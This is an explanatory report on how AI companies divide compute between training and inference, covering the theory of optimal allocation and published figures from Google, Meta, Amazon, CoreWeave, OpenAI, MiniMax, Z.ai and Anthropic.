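# How AI compute divides between inference and training

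## What is being divided, and what theory predicts

Modern artificial intelligence runs on specialised processors called AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips. Companies use them to develop models and then to run them. The core of development is training, which uses data or feedback to adjust a model's parameters (the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine its output). Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. Compute means the work the chips do or their capacity to do it. How companies divide it between these uses affects how much electricity AI will need as its user base grows and which kinds of chip are worth building. Published figures for inference's share of compute range from about 5% to 90%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between companies, but a good deal of it arises because people use the same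 name for different measurements.

Serving is inference for users and customers, but developers also run inference for their own purposes. R&D compute is all the compute a developer spends on making models, and the final training run, which produces the released version of a model, is only part of it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the other parts: experiments at various scales, synthetic training data generation, tests of ideas before a company commits to a run, and models that are never released. Because final runs are the smaller part of R&D spending, inference's share is higher when serving is compared with final runs alone than when it is compared with all of R&D.

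### Inference inside training

Language models read and write tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. In pre-training, the first stage, the model processes a fixed body of text and learns to predict each next token. Developers use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes several attempts at a problem, called rollouts. A checker or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. The adjusted model then has to write new rollouts, because the old ones came from the model before the adjustment. Producing a rollout is mechanically the same as inference.

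Rollouts often take up most of the time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collect earlier measurements that put them at roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of a training step. Their own test, on shorter production-style answers, gave 49%, and 58% on a variant with longer reasoning. One small project published its bill. According to *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on Cantonese language models in two sizes, reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours against 327 for all the project's other training stages, and generation filled 81% of a typical step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger. Multiply that out and something like 70% of the GPU-hours in the successful runs went on generating text. (The project built on existing models, so the original pre-training is not in the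 bill.)

Calling all this inference would still mislead for some purposes. Gholipour and colleagues point out that rollouts use the same software engines as deployed models but differ from ordinary serving because the slowest attempts hold up the whole step and the token probabilities must match the ones that the training software computes. The difference may not matter to a chip designer, since rollouts and serving share a bottleneck, which *SortedRL* (2026) identifies as the speed at which chips can read from memory. But it is very important for working out how much compute reaches customers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference at deployment from inference within a training programme because the two have different consequences for policy.

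Models also write text that later models train on, and developers' staff use them for research. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring". When an engineer there has a model write the code for an experiment, the chips are running inference for R&D, so the company's accountants could justify recording the expense as either inference or R&D.

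### One fleet, several shares

A share also needs a unit. People state it in operations (individual multiplications and additions), energy, chip capacity, cloud spending or chip sellers' revenue. For example, a hypothetical company has 1,000 AI chips of equal peak speed, half for training and half for serving. The training chips run at 40% of their peak arithmetic speed (40% utilisation), and the serving chips run at 10%. The serving chips are older and rent for half the price of the training chips. They also draw three quarters as much power, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. All of this year's new chips went to training.

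| Unit | Training | Serving | Serving as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Energy | 500 | 375 | 43% |
| Cloud spending | 500 | 250 | 33% |
| Operations | 200 | 50 | 20% |
| This year's chip revenue | all | none | 0% |

All five figures are correct, and the assumptions behind them are not extreme. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) cites utilisation of 40–60% for training and as little as 1% for inference. A chip can process all of a prompt's tokens in one pass, which is efficient, but it has to generate output tokens one after another. Serving can also use cheaper hardware, because engineers can store a finished model's parameters at lower numerical precision so that it fits on chips with less memory. The paper's cost example uses one version of an Nvidia chip for training and a version with half the memory for serving.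 Some inference runs on ordinary processors, which add to a data centre's electricity bill but are not counted as AI chips. Money and operations also divide differently within R&D because, as Denain and Wu note, experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

Even "capacity" has more than one meaning. The index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates chips for inference by their memory and the links between chips, as well as by operations per second. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) combines this index with chip sales and finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

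### Operations per token

Passing one token through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Inference requires only this step, but training also requires working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. That takes about 4N more operations, for a total of about 6N per token.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations. Inference takes 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so it equals training after 3 × 10^13 tokens, or 30 trillion. The model's size cancels out, so the two are always equal at three tokens served for every token of training. After 90 trillion tokens served, inference accounts for 75% of operations, counting only the final training run. Tokens served include those in users' prompts as well as those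 in the answers. The rule is approximate because it ignores the extra work that long documents add. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters.

Ege Erdil began from this arithmetic in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In early 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training sets for leading models were then on the order of 10 trillion tokens. A year of serving therefore used about as much compute as a training run. Nothing obvious stops one from being much larger than the other, and Erdil proposed an explanation for why they were similar.

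### The argument for parity

Developers can improve a model's performance by using more compute to train it or more compute on each question it answers. Suppose that ten times the training compute allows a tenth of the inference compute at equal quality. A lab that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 operations) on training and 100 on inference can then switch to 10 on each, which cuts the total from 101 to 20. Under this trade-off, the product of the two amounts stays fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, just as a square has the shortest perimeter of all rectangles with the same area.

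The general version lets the exchange rate vary. Say that β orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more training save α orders of magnitude of inference. Starting from amounts T and I, a step of size t along the line of equal performance changes the total to

10^(βt)·T + 10^(−αt)·I

If T and I already give the smallest total, the slope of this sum at t = 0 must be zero. Differentiating and dropping a constant factor gives βT − αI = 0, so αI = βT. Training therefore gets α/(α+β) of the total and inference gets β/(α+β).

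In Erdil's second example, a lab has 300 zettaFLOP, and one order of magnitude more training compute saves two orders of magnitude of inference compute (β = 1, α = 2). An even split of 150 and 150 wastes compute, because using 0.1 orders of magnitude more for training and 0.2 less for inference gives the same performance with a total of about 283. The new amounts are 189 for training and 95 for inference, almost exactly the two-to-one ratio that the formula gives. Starting from 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same step raises the total to 315, and the reverse step raises it to 317.

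A lopsided split therefore requires a similarly uneven exchange rate. For inference to get ten times as much compute as training, β would have to be ten times α. The exchange rate only has to hold near the choices that developers actually make.

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) provided the evidence on that rate by estimating how far several techniques can shift compute between training and inference. A developer can train a smaller model for longer, so that each token it later generates takes less compute. The developer can also prune a model by deleting parameters after training. Game-playing programs can search through more possible moves before choosing one. A model can also attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, which works especially well when answers are easy to check, as with code that must pass a test. The last column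 below applies Erdil's formula to the paper's figures.

| Technique | Span in training (orders of magnitude) | Span in inference (orders of magnitude) | Implied inference share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, longer training | 1.2 | 0.7 | 63% |
| Search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | 50% |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | 1 | 1.45 | 41% |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 33% |

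This use of the formula is rough, because the formula calls for the exchange rate at a developer's current position rather than an average over the whole span. Still, nothing in the table comes near ten to one. Villalobos and Atkinson gave no figure for chain of thought, the technique closest to today's reasoning models. A later paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. To score 70%, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, compared with 111,300 for the larger ones. That is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude (MIRI's text gives 1.4). The difference in operations is probably smaller, since smaller models use fewer operations per token. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*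 equates ten times more inference with half to one order of magnitude of pre-training, which gives an inference share of 33% to 50% in Erdil's formula.

### When the exchange runs out

Erdil thought his conclusion was most likely to fail if developers ran out of known ways to save inference compute. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise limits the tradeoff between training and inference compute to a range that often spans a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns outside it. Sardana and colleagues show how returns diminish for the most widely used technique, training a smaller model for longer.

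They start from the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It estimates a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, from its parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to some 400 training runs. The rule of thumb from this work is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter for a fixed training budget. The law does not account for the model's use after training. Sardana and colleagues instead fix the loss and minimise 6ND + 2ND_inf, where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process once deployed. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use would do best to train a 7-billion-parameter model on more data, which saves 17% of all operations. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model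 and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28%.

These results imply that the change lowers inference from about 52% of operations to 34% in the first case, and from about 68% to 43% in the second. So a developer that plans well for heavy use ends up with a smaller inference share than one that ignores it. But under the formula, a model below a certain size cannot reach a given loss with any amount of data, because the term A/N^a alone would exceed the target. As expected use grows, the best model approaches that size, each further saving in inference requires more extra training than the last, and the optimal inference share rises past parity towards 100%.

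It is hard to say how close real models are to the floor. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest size, and at up to 1,000 for the larger ones. But the gains were smaller than a formula fitted to ordinary runs would predict. Developers already train models with many tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

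The method assumes that a model answers each question once. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that studies of total compute had minimised pre-training loss and left out any extra effort at inference. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, address part of this gap by choosing model size, training tokens and the number of attempts k together. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. With equal budgets on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a heavily trained model of 37 million parameters could make about 27 attempts and succeeded 49.9% of the time. The best model near the Chinchilla ratio had 455 million parameters, could make about two attempts, and succeeded 27.3% of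 the time. The small models also did better on the other seven tasks. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the measure counts a success if any attempt is right, which is useful only where something can pick out the right one. The method also takes the training and inference budgets as given, so it shows a developer how to use each budget but not how to divide compute between them.

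### Demand, memory and experiments

Both Erdil and Sardana's group assume that a developer knows in advance how much use a model will get. If a lab plans for 10 units of training compute and 10 of inference, but the model gets ten times the expected use, inference takes 100 units, or 91% of the total. The lab can rebalance only with its next model. Underestimates like this seem likely at present, because Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

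When each new model uses more compute than the last, inference's share of compute in a single year is lower than its share over a model's lifetime. The theory concerns a model's lifetime, but most published figures cover a calendar period in which a company serves one model and trains the next. Suppose every model uses as much compute for inference as for training, is served during the year after its training, and uses three times the compute of the one before. Each year, training the new model then takes three times as much compute as serving the old one. Inference's share is therefore 25% in any year, although it is 50% over each model's lifetime.

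Once memory is taken into account, the theory predicts shares of spending rather than shares of operations. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* works through the example of a model that occupies 1.6 terabytes on 20 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the parameters from memory takes 27 milliseconds, so utilisation is around 0.2%. Operators raise utilisation by batching, which means handling many requests in one pass so that the parameters are read once for all of them. Even so, an inference operation usually costs more than a training operation. Erdil counted memory among the lesser complications, and his derivation still holds if T and I stand for money, because a constant price per operation multiplies each term without changing the exponents. If the exchange is even and inference operations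 cost ten times as much as training operations, the lab should spend half its money on each side, and inference will account for only 9% of operations. Sardana and colleagues found a similar gap between operations and cost. For the quality of a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 2 trillion tokens of inference, the Chinchilla design needs only 1.3% more operations than the design that needs the fewest, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

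Erdil's model also leaves out experiments. Suppose a lab uses four times as much compute for experiments as for its final training run. If that ratio holds at any scale, each increase in the final run requires five times that much additional compute in total, and the derivation gives inference as much compute as all of R&D. If the experiments instead take a fixed amount of compute whatever the size of the final run, they don't affect the best balance between that run and inference. The final run, inference and experiments then use compute in the ratio 1:1:4, and inference accounts for 17% of the total. Actual research presumably falls between these cases, since some experiments grow with the models they prepare for and others inform several models at once. An even exchange rate is therefore compatible with an inference share of 50% or 17%, and only evidence about how companies run their research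 can narrow that down.

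## What Google, Meta, Amazon and other operators reported about their own machines

A few companies that run AI in their own data centres have published measurements of what their machines do. The most detailed figures date from before chatbots, when the main jobs were ranking search results, choosing advertisements and recommending posts. People then mostly called the field machine learning, a term that covers all software that learns from data, including language models.

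### Google's three weeks in April

Google's figure is the best documented. In early 2022 Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, estimated how much of Google's energy went to machine learning during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. They counted every GPU and every TPU (Google's own AI chip), along with their dedicated servers and network equipment and overheads such as cooling. The GPUs and TPUs ran virtually all training and most inference. The remaining inference ran on ordinary processors (CPUs) that also did other work. The researchers estimated its energy use by measuring how much CPU time went to inference software libraries, then converting that time into energy using power sensors in the servers.

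Machine learning took 10–15% of Google's energy in each of the three weeks measured. According to *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022), about 60% of that went to inference and 40% to training in every year. These figures include research, development and testing, so the 60% is roughly inference's share of the energy used for inference and all R&D combined. But the researchers sorted work by type of run, so the 60% presumably includes some inference done for R&D.

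The researchers thought they had probably counted too much CPU energy, because some of the libraries also do work unrelated to machine learning and some of the CPUs sit in servers already counted. Both errors inflate inference's share, but they would have to be large to account for its lead over training. If a tenth of all the energy counted should have been left out, inference's share would fall from 60% to 56%. It would take a fifth to bring the share down to half.

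The work has changed since then. Google used 15.4 terawatt-hours in 2020, and training took roughly 4–6% of its energy if the April weeks were typical. Training GLaM, which Patterson and colleagues call the largest language model trained in 2021, took about 0.004% of a year's energy. Google's biggest language model therefore accounted for roughly a thousandth of its training energy, and many other models and experiments used the rest. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the last of the three weeks. A company that now trains and serves very large language models can't be assumed to have the same split, and Google's figures don't show whether training's share has risen or fallen.

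This share also measures only energy. Machine learning performed 70–80% of Google's arithmetic operations while using 10–15% of its energy. Patterson and colleagues say this is partly because fetching data from main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as a single 16-bit operation.

### Google's energy per prompt

Google's more recent study of AI energy, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), does not update the split, because it measures the energy used to answer prompts in the Gemini assistant and leaves training to future work. The median text prompt took 0.24 watt-hours, counting the AI chips, the CPUs and memory in the same machines, cooling and other overheads, and machines kept idle in case traffic rises or other machines fail. Counting only the active AI chips gives 0.10 watt-hours. Any comparison of serving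 with training therefore has to treat idle machines and overheads the same way on both sides, or the difference in accounting alone can shift the share a lot.

At the study's median of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, a billion prompts a day would use about 88 gigawatt-hours a year. If the April week was typical, all of Google's inference in 2020 used 0.9 to 1.4 terawatt-hours, more than ten times as much. The comparison is rough, because long prompts would pull the average above the median and because it leaves out images, video and the AI features in Google's other products. Still, it suggests that a company like Google was already doing a lot of inference before it had a chatbot.

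Elsworth and colleagues also found that the median prompt had used 33 times as much energy a year earlier. At that energy per prompt, the same billion prompts a day would have used 2.9 terawatt-hours a year, more than all of Google's machine learning used in 2020. An estimate of inference's share of energy use can quickly go out of date if serving becomes more efficient at this pace and training does not.

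### Meta and the weight of recommendation

Meta, then called Facebook, reported a higher share for inference, but in a different unit. *Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2021) divided the power capacity of the company's AI machines into roughly 10% for experimentation, 20% for training and 70% for inference. Power capacity is the electricity the machines can draw, whether or not they draw it.

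Their figures for inference's share are lower for individual models. One recommendation model, RM1, used 31% of its energy for data processing, 29% for experimentation and training, and 40% for inference. Excluding data processing, which the Google count doesn't list separately, inference's share is 58%. The researchers also estimated operational carbon, which covers emissions from the electricity the machines use but not from manufacturing them. For five recommendation models, including RM1, these emissions were split about evenly between training and inference. For a translation model, inference accounted for 65%.

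These six models used the vast majority of Facebook's inference compute, so they are unlikely to have come out well below 70% just because they were unusual. A more likely explanation is that the 70% figure measures capacity while the lower one measures energy. Serving machines have to handle the busiest hour and answer quickly, so they spend a lot of time at partial load, while training jobs can wait in a queue. For 70% of the capacity to use half of the energy, the serving machines would have to run at about 43% of the average load of the others. That difference seems plausible, though Wu and colleagues do not reconcile the figures themselves, and the two breakdowns do not cover exactly the same work.

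Recommendation needs so much inference because the system makes many predictions for each item a user sees. When someone opens a feed, the system estimates how likely that person is to respond to each candidate post or advertisement, most of which never reach the screen. It can't reuse the scores for other people, and they soon go out of date. Facebook's data centres made trillions of predictions a day for billions of users, or something like a thousand per person. *Beyond Efficiency* (Wu, Acun and colleagues, 2024) reports that recommendation accounted for 79% of the processor time the company spent on AI inference in 2018.

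But recommendation models also need a lot of training, because people's interests change and new posts keep arriving. Facebook updated the models' parameters continuously from recent data, which the researchers counted as training. This is probably why compute for these models split evenly between training and inference despite their enormous traffic, while the translation model leaned towards inference. Languages change slowly, and Facebook retrained its translation models weekly, compared with hourly for the models behind its search service. A company's inference share can depend as much on how often it retrains its models as on how many people use the product.

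Facebook's individual training jobs were small. The median job for a production model took about three GPU-days, and 99% took no more than 125. Patterson and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-3 language model took 405 GPU-years in 2020, equal to about 50,000 of Facebook's median jobs (though the chips were not identical). A company that trains models of that kind needs compute for large training runs, which hardly appear in Facebook's figures.

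Even so, training was already gaining slightly at Facebook. Over a year and a half, the company's training capacity grew 2.9-fold and its inference capacity 2.5-fold. If the 20:70 ratio describes the end of that period, inference's share of the two combined fell from about 80% to 78%. The 2024 paper does not update the split, since it takes its ratios for the translation and recommendation models from the earlier study. It does show training growing fast elsewhere in the company, as training Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's language models, caused more than six times the emissions of training its predecessor, Llama 2 70B.

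### Amazon's 90%

The highest widely circulated figure comes from a press release of 28 November 2018, in which Amazon (2018) announced 13 machine learning services and features. Amazon put spending on inference at nine dollars for every dollar spent on training, but gave no source for the ratio. The figure appears in the description of Elastic Inference, a service that let customers rent part of a GPU's power for inference instead of a whole GPU. The next item in the release is Inferentia, an inference chip that Amazon designed.

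A year later, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, began renting out machines with the new chip. AWS's launch post, *Amazon EC2 Update*, attributes the figure to customers, who had told the company that inference could account for "up to 90%" of the cost of their machine learning work. The figure therefore describes customers' costs, not how Amazon used its own machines. The post also gives it as a maximum, while the press release had given it as a typical value. Andy Jassy, who then ran AWS, made a weaker claim on stage. According to ZDNet's *AWS announces EC2 instance based on custom-built Inferentia chip*, he said predictions make up the majority of costs for those who do a lot of machine learning "at scale and in production".

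Some customers probably did have bills like that. Many of them used fairly small models for jobs such as detecting fraud or recognising objects. Amazon said in the 2018 release that developers could train a standard image recognition model in 14 minutes, using many GPUs at once. After training, a customer might keep a rented GPU running day and night in case a request came in. Amazon said these machines had relatively low utilisation, and the software company Autodesk expected Elastic Inference to cut its costs by 75% by removing idle GPU capacity.

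A good part of the nine dollars therefore paid for idle chips. If every customer had saved 75%, the maximum Amazon advertised, the nine dollars would have become $2.25. Inference's share of spending would have dropped from 90% to 69% with the same number of predictions.

AWS was still using a version of the claim in 2026. Its product page for the same machines, *Amazon EC2 Inf1 Instances*, puts inference at "up to 90% of the infrastructure spend" for developing and running machine learning applications. But Jassy, by then chief executive of Amazon, wrote in his April 2025 letter to shareholders that training still accounted for a large amount of AI spending and that inference "will represent the overwhelming majority of future AI cost" (quoted in CRN Asia's *Andy Jassy*). This conflicts with the idea that inference had already been taking 90% of AI spending since 2018.

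### What a landlord can see

CoreWeave, an American cloud company, rents Nvidia chips to most of the leading AI developers and had more than a gigawatt of active power by the spring of 2026. During CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) in May, an analyst asked its chief executive, Michael Intrator, how fast inference was growing as a share of that power. Intrator replied that CoreWeave does not know exactly, because customers keep moving their work between training and inference on the same machines. But he extrapolated from the power that the machines draw and thought inference was using "materially in excess of 50%" of the company's compute.

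Intrator did not explain how the extrapolation works. It presumably relies on power use, since a large training run keeps thousands of chips near full power for weeks, while serving rises and falls with users' daily activity. Some of CoreWeave's "inference" could therefore be reinforcement learning rollouts, which would be hard to distinguish from serving by their power use. Intrator also had a reason to welcome a high inference share, which he called "a wonderful thing" for CoreWeave because customers who sell their models' output can afford to keep renting.

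He also said that customers typically rent the newest generation of chips for training and move them to inference when the next generation arrives. In such a fleet, fast growth keeps the inference share down. Suppose every chip spends two years on training and then three on inference, and the company installs twice as many chips each year as the year before. Each chip spends 60% of its life on inference, but at any time only 7 chips in 31, or 23%, are old enough to be doing it. CoreWeave had almost tripled its active power since the beginning of 2025. If its estimate is right, customers must be putting many fairly new chips straight into inference.

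Even an accurate figure for CoreWeave would not show how any one customer divides its compute, because a developer can rent from CoreWeave for one purpose and use other clouds for the rest. AI developers' own accounts suggest lower inference shares.

Google now has the same difficulty with part of its fleet. Alphabet, its parent company, expected about half, or just over half, of its machine learning compute in 2026 to go to its cloud business. Cloud customers both train and run models, so this figure doesn't directly measure inference. If Google repeated its April measurement today, a large part of the result would depend on what its customers had chosen to do that week.

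| Operator | Year | Unit | Scope | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2019–2021 | Energy | All machine learning, including research, in one week of April each year | about 60% |
| Meta | 2021 | Power capacity | AI machines for experimentation, training and inference | about 70% |
| Meta | 2021 | Energy | One recommendation model, including data processing | about 40% |
| Meta | 2021 | Operational carbon | Five recommendation models | about 50% |
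| Meta | 2021 | Operational carbon | One translation model | 65% |
| Amazon | 2018–2019 | Spending | Customers' machine learning costs, as described by Amazon | 90%, later "up to 90%" |
| CoreWeave | 2026 | Compute, estimated from power draw | Machines rented to customers | well over 50% |

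## What AI developers' accounts show

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips from cloud companies, so the division of their compute appears in their accounts as a division of costs. Companies report the direct cost of delivering a product, which for an AI developer is largely serving, as cost of revenue, and the cost of making new models as research and development (R&D). Accounts separate serving from R&D better than power meters do, because an accountant would normally record reinforcement learning rollouts as R&D. But the figures are in dollars, many became public through journalists, and companies have some freedom in how they classify costs.

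### OpenAI in 2024

The best-known split comes from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. The Information and The New York Times reported that the company was spending $3 billion that year on compute for training, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute amortised over "multiple years". The $1 billion was therefore only part of the research compute cost, which OpenAI was spreading over several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, which makes the full amount $2 billion. Since nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes research from training, Epoch combined the two, giving $5 billion for R&D compute. Inference is then $1.8 billion out of $6.8 billion, or 26%.

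The two-year schedule is a guess, but it doesn't affect the result much. Inference's share is 31% if OpenAI paid only the $1 billion, and 23% if it spread the cost over three years. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites another report by The Information, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on inference and hosting at $2.4 billion. That would make the share 32%. The September documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year.

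Epoch then estimated what OpenAI had paid for final training runs alone. It counted models that OpenAI released or announced between about the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, because models come out some months after they are trained. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimated was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle, such as 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2, come to about $350 million. For the other models, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, Epoch estimated the number of operations and converted it into dollars. Its estimate for all the final runs together was about half a billion dollars.

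If the total counts inference and those final runs, instead of inference and R&D, the same $1.8 billion of inference makes up 79% of it rather than 26%. OpenAI spent most of its compute money in 2024 on developing models, but it also spent several times more on running models than on training the ones it released. The 79% figure is less certain than the 26%. At the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 alone would have cost $1.2 billion, and inference's share would be 60% or a little less.

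Inference cost nearly four times as much as the final training runs, but only slightly more than a third as much as R&D as a whole. Erdil's parity argument predicts equal amounts for an even exchange rate, which neither comparison shows.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts first. Denain and Wu used these accounts to check whether final runs were a small part of R&D at these companies too. They compared 12 months of R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later.

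They calculated a run's cost by dividing its number of operations by the speed a chip actually achieves, which gives chip-hours, and multiplying by the hourly rental price. For example, a run of 3 × 10^24 operations on chips with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, at 25% utilisation, takes about 3.4 million chip-hours and costs $7 million at $2 an hour. At 5% utilisation, which is plausible for reinforcement learning, the same number of operations would cost five times as much.

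Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The table combines these percentages with spending figures that Epoch AI took from MiniMax's and Z.ai's listing documents. The periods do not match exactly, so the last row is approximate.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
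| R&D compute | $5 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Final runs as a share of R&D compute | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Inference share of spending, counting all R&D compute | 26% | 21% | 5% |
| Inference share of spending, counting only final runs | 79% | 54% | 29% |

Z.ai's 5% is about the lowest published inference share, and fast growth probably explains part of it. Denain and Wu put Z.ai's spending on R&D compute at $216 million for the 12 months to June 2025. If $183 million of that fell in the second half, spending rose more than fivefold between the two halves, and customers could barely have started using the models it paid for. Z.ai's revenue in those last six months was only $27 million. Both companies also let anyone download many of their models, and when other people run these, the cost appears in other people's accounts.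 Counting all compute would not necessarily raise the inference share, though, because Z.ai's R&D figure covers only computing services it bought from others, not the hardware it owns or leases.

MiniMax's figures are slightly inconsistent. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the 12 months to September 2025, while Epoch's other tabulation gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. If the nine-month figure is right, the 12-month total should be higher, and final runs were somewhat less than 22.6% of it. The 22.6% estimate also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run Denain and Wu estimated to cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models' final runs, the share would be about 12%, but that understates the share for the rest of the company because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

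Companies that trail the leaders might be expected to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs, since they can copy ideas that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to settle the question. Companies can also catch up by training on a leading model's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to do this. If it did, some of the compute Anthropic used for inference also generated training data for MiniMax.

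### OpenAI in 2025

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference in 2025. They start from revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported gross margin of 33%, meaning that a third of revenue was left after the cost of inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported cloud compute spending that year at $16.3 billion. Based on these figures, inference made up 54% of that spending, leaving $7.5 billion for R&D compute.

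On these numbers, inference's share doubled in a year. Inference spending grew almost fivefold from $1.8 billion, or 3.7-fold from the alternative figure of $2.4 billion, while R&D compute grew by only half. Accounting may explain some of the change. According to The Information, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion of its 2025 inference money on paying users, which leaves roughly $4 billion for free ChatGPT users. A company could reasonably count that $4 billion as a cost of either delivering its product or attracting customers.

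Sevilla and colleagues think that OpenAI counted inference for free users as sales and marketing in at least some of its figures. The Information first reported sales and marketing costs of $300 million for 2024. It later reported $2 billion for the first half of 2025 and described this as nearly double the amount for all of 2024, which implies about $1 billion for 2024. The researchers think the later figures include inference for free users and the earlier one does not, though they are least sure of this item. If they are right, the $1.8 billion figure for inference in 2024 may be missing about $700 million spent on free users. Adding it would raise inference's share that year from 26% to 33%, so the share would still have risen a lot in 2025. Counting only inference for paying users would lower the 2025 share from 54% to 38%.

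Sevilla and colleagues also use a lower share when they divide employees' pay between running models and developing them, assuming that 40% of compute goes to inference. This figure may be left over from before March 2026, when they raised their estimate of inference costs. Including researchers' pay in the total would also give a share close to 40%, since they estimate all R&D spending in 2025 at $15 billion, and the $8.8 billion for inference is 37% of the two combined.

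Sevilla and colleagues' main calculation compares costs over one model's time as OpenAI's flagship, which is closer to what the theory is about than a calendar year. GPT-5 was the flagship from August to December 2025, and OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference for all its products in that time. It had spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before the launch. Inference was therefore 44% of the combined total, and its share of compute alone was probably higher because the $5 billion presumably includes pay. But the four-month R&D period is arbitrary. It starts in April, when OpenAI released its previous reasoning model, o3, and Sevilla and colleagues note that GPT-5 also drew on earlier research.

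### Anthropic's falling share

The usual figures for Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 are $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, which makes inference's share 40%. Only the training figure was reported, by The Information in December 2025, along with projected revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. Epoch derived the inference figure by treating the other 60% of revenue as spending on inference. The two figures add up to $6.8 billion, which is also The Information's figure for Anthropic's cloud compute that year, so they seem unlikely to leave out a large expense.

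On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit in the United States before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and that less than a third of it went to serving customers. The article's summary attributes the split to the filing but calls the customers' part "estimated", so it is unclear whether Anthropic or Downing made the estimate.

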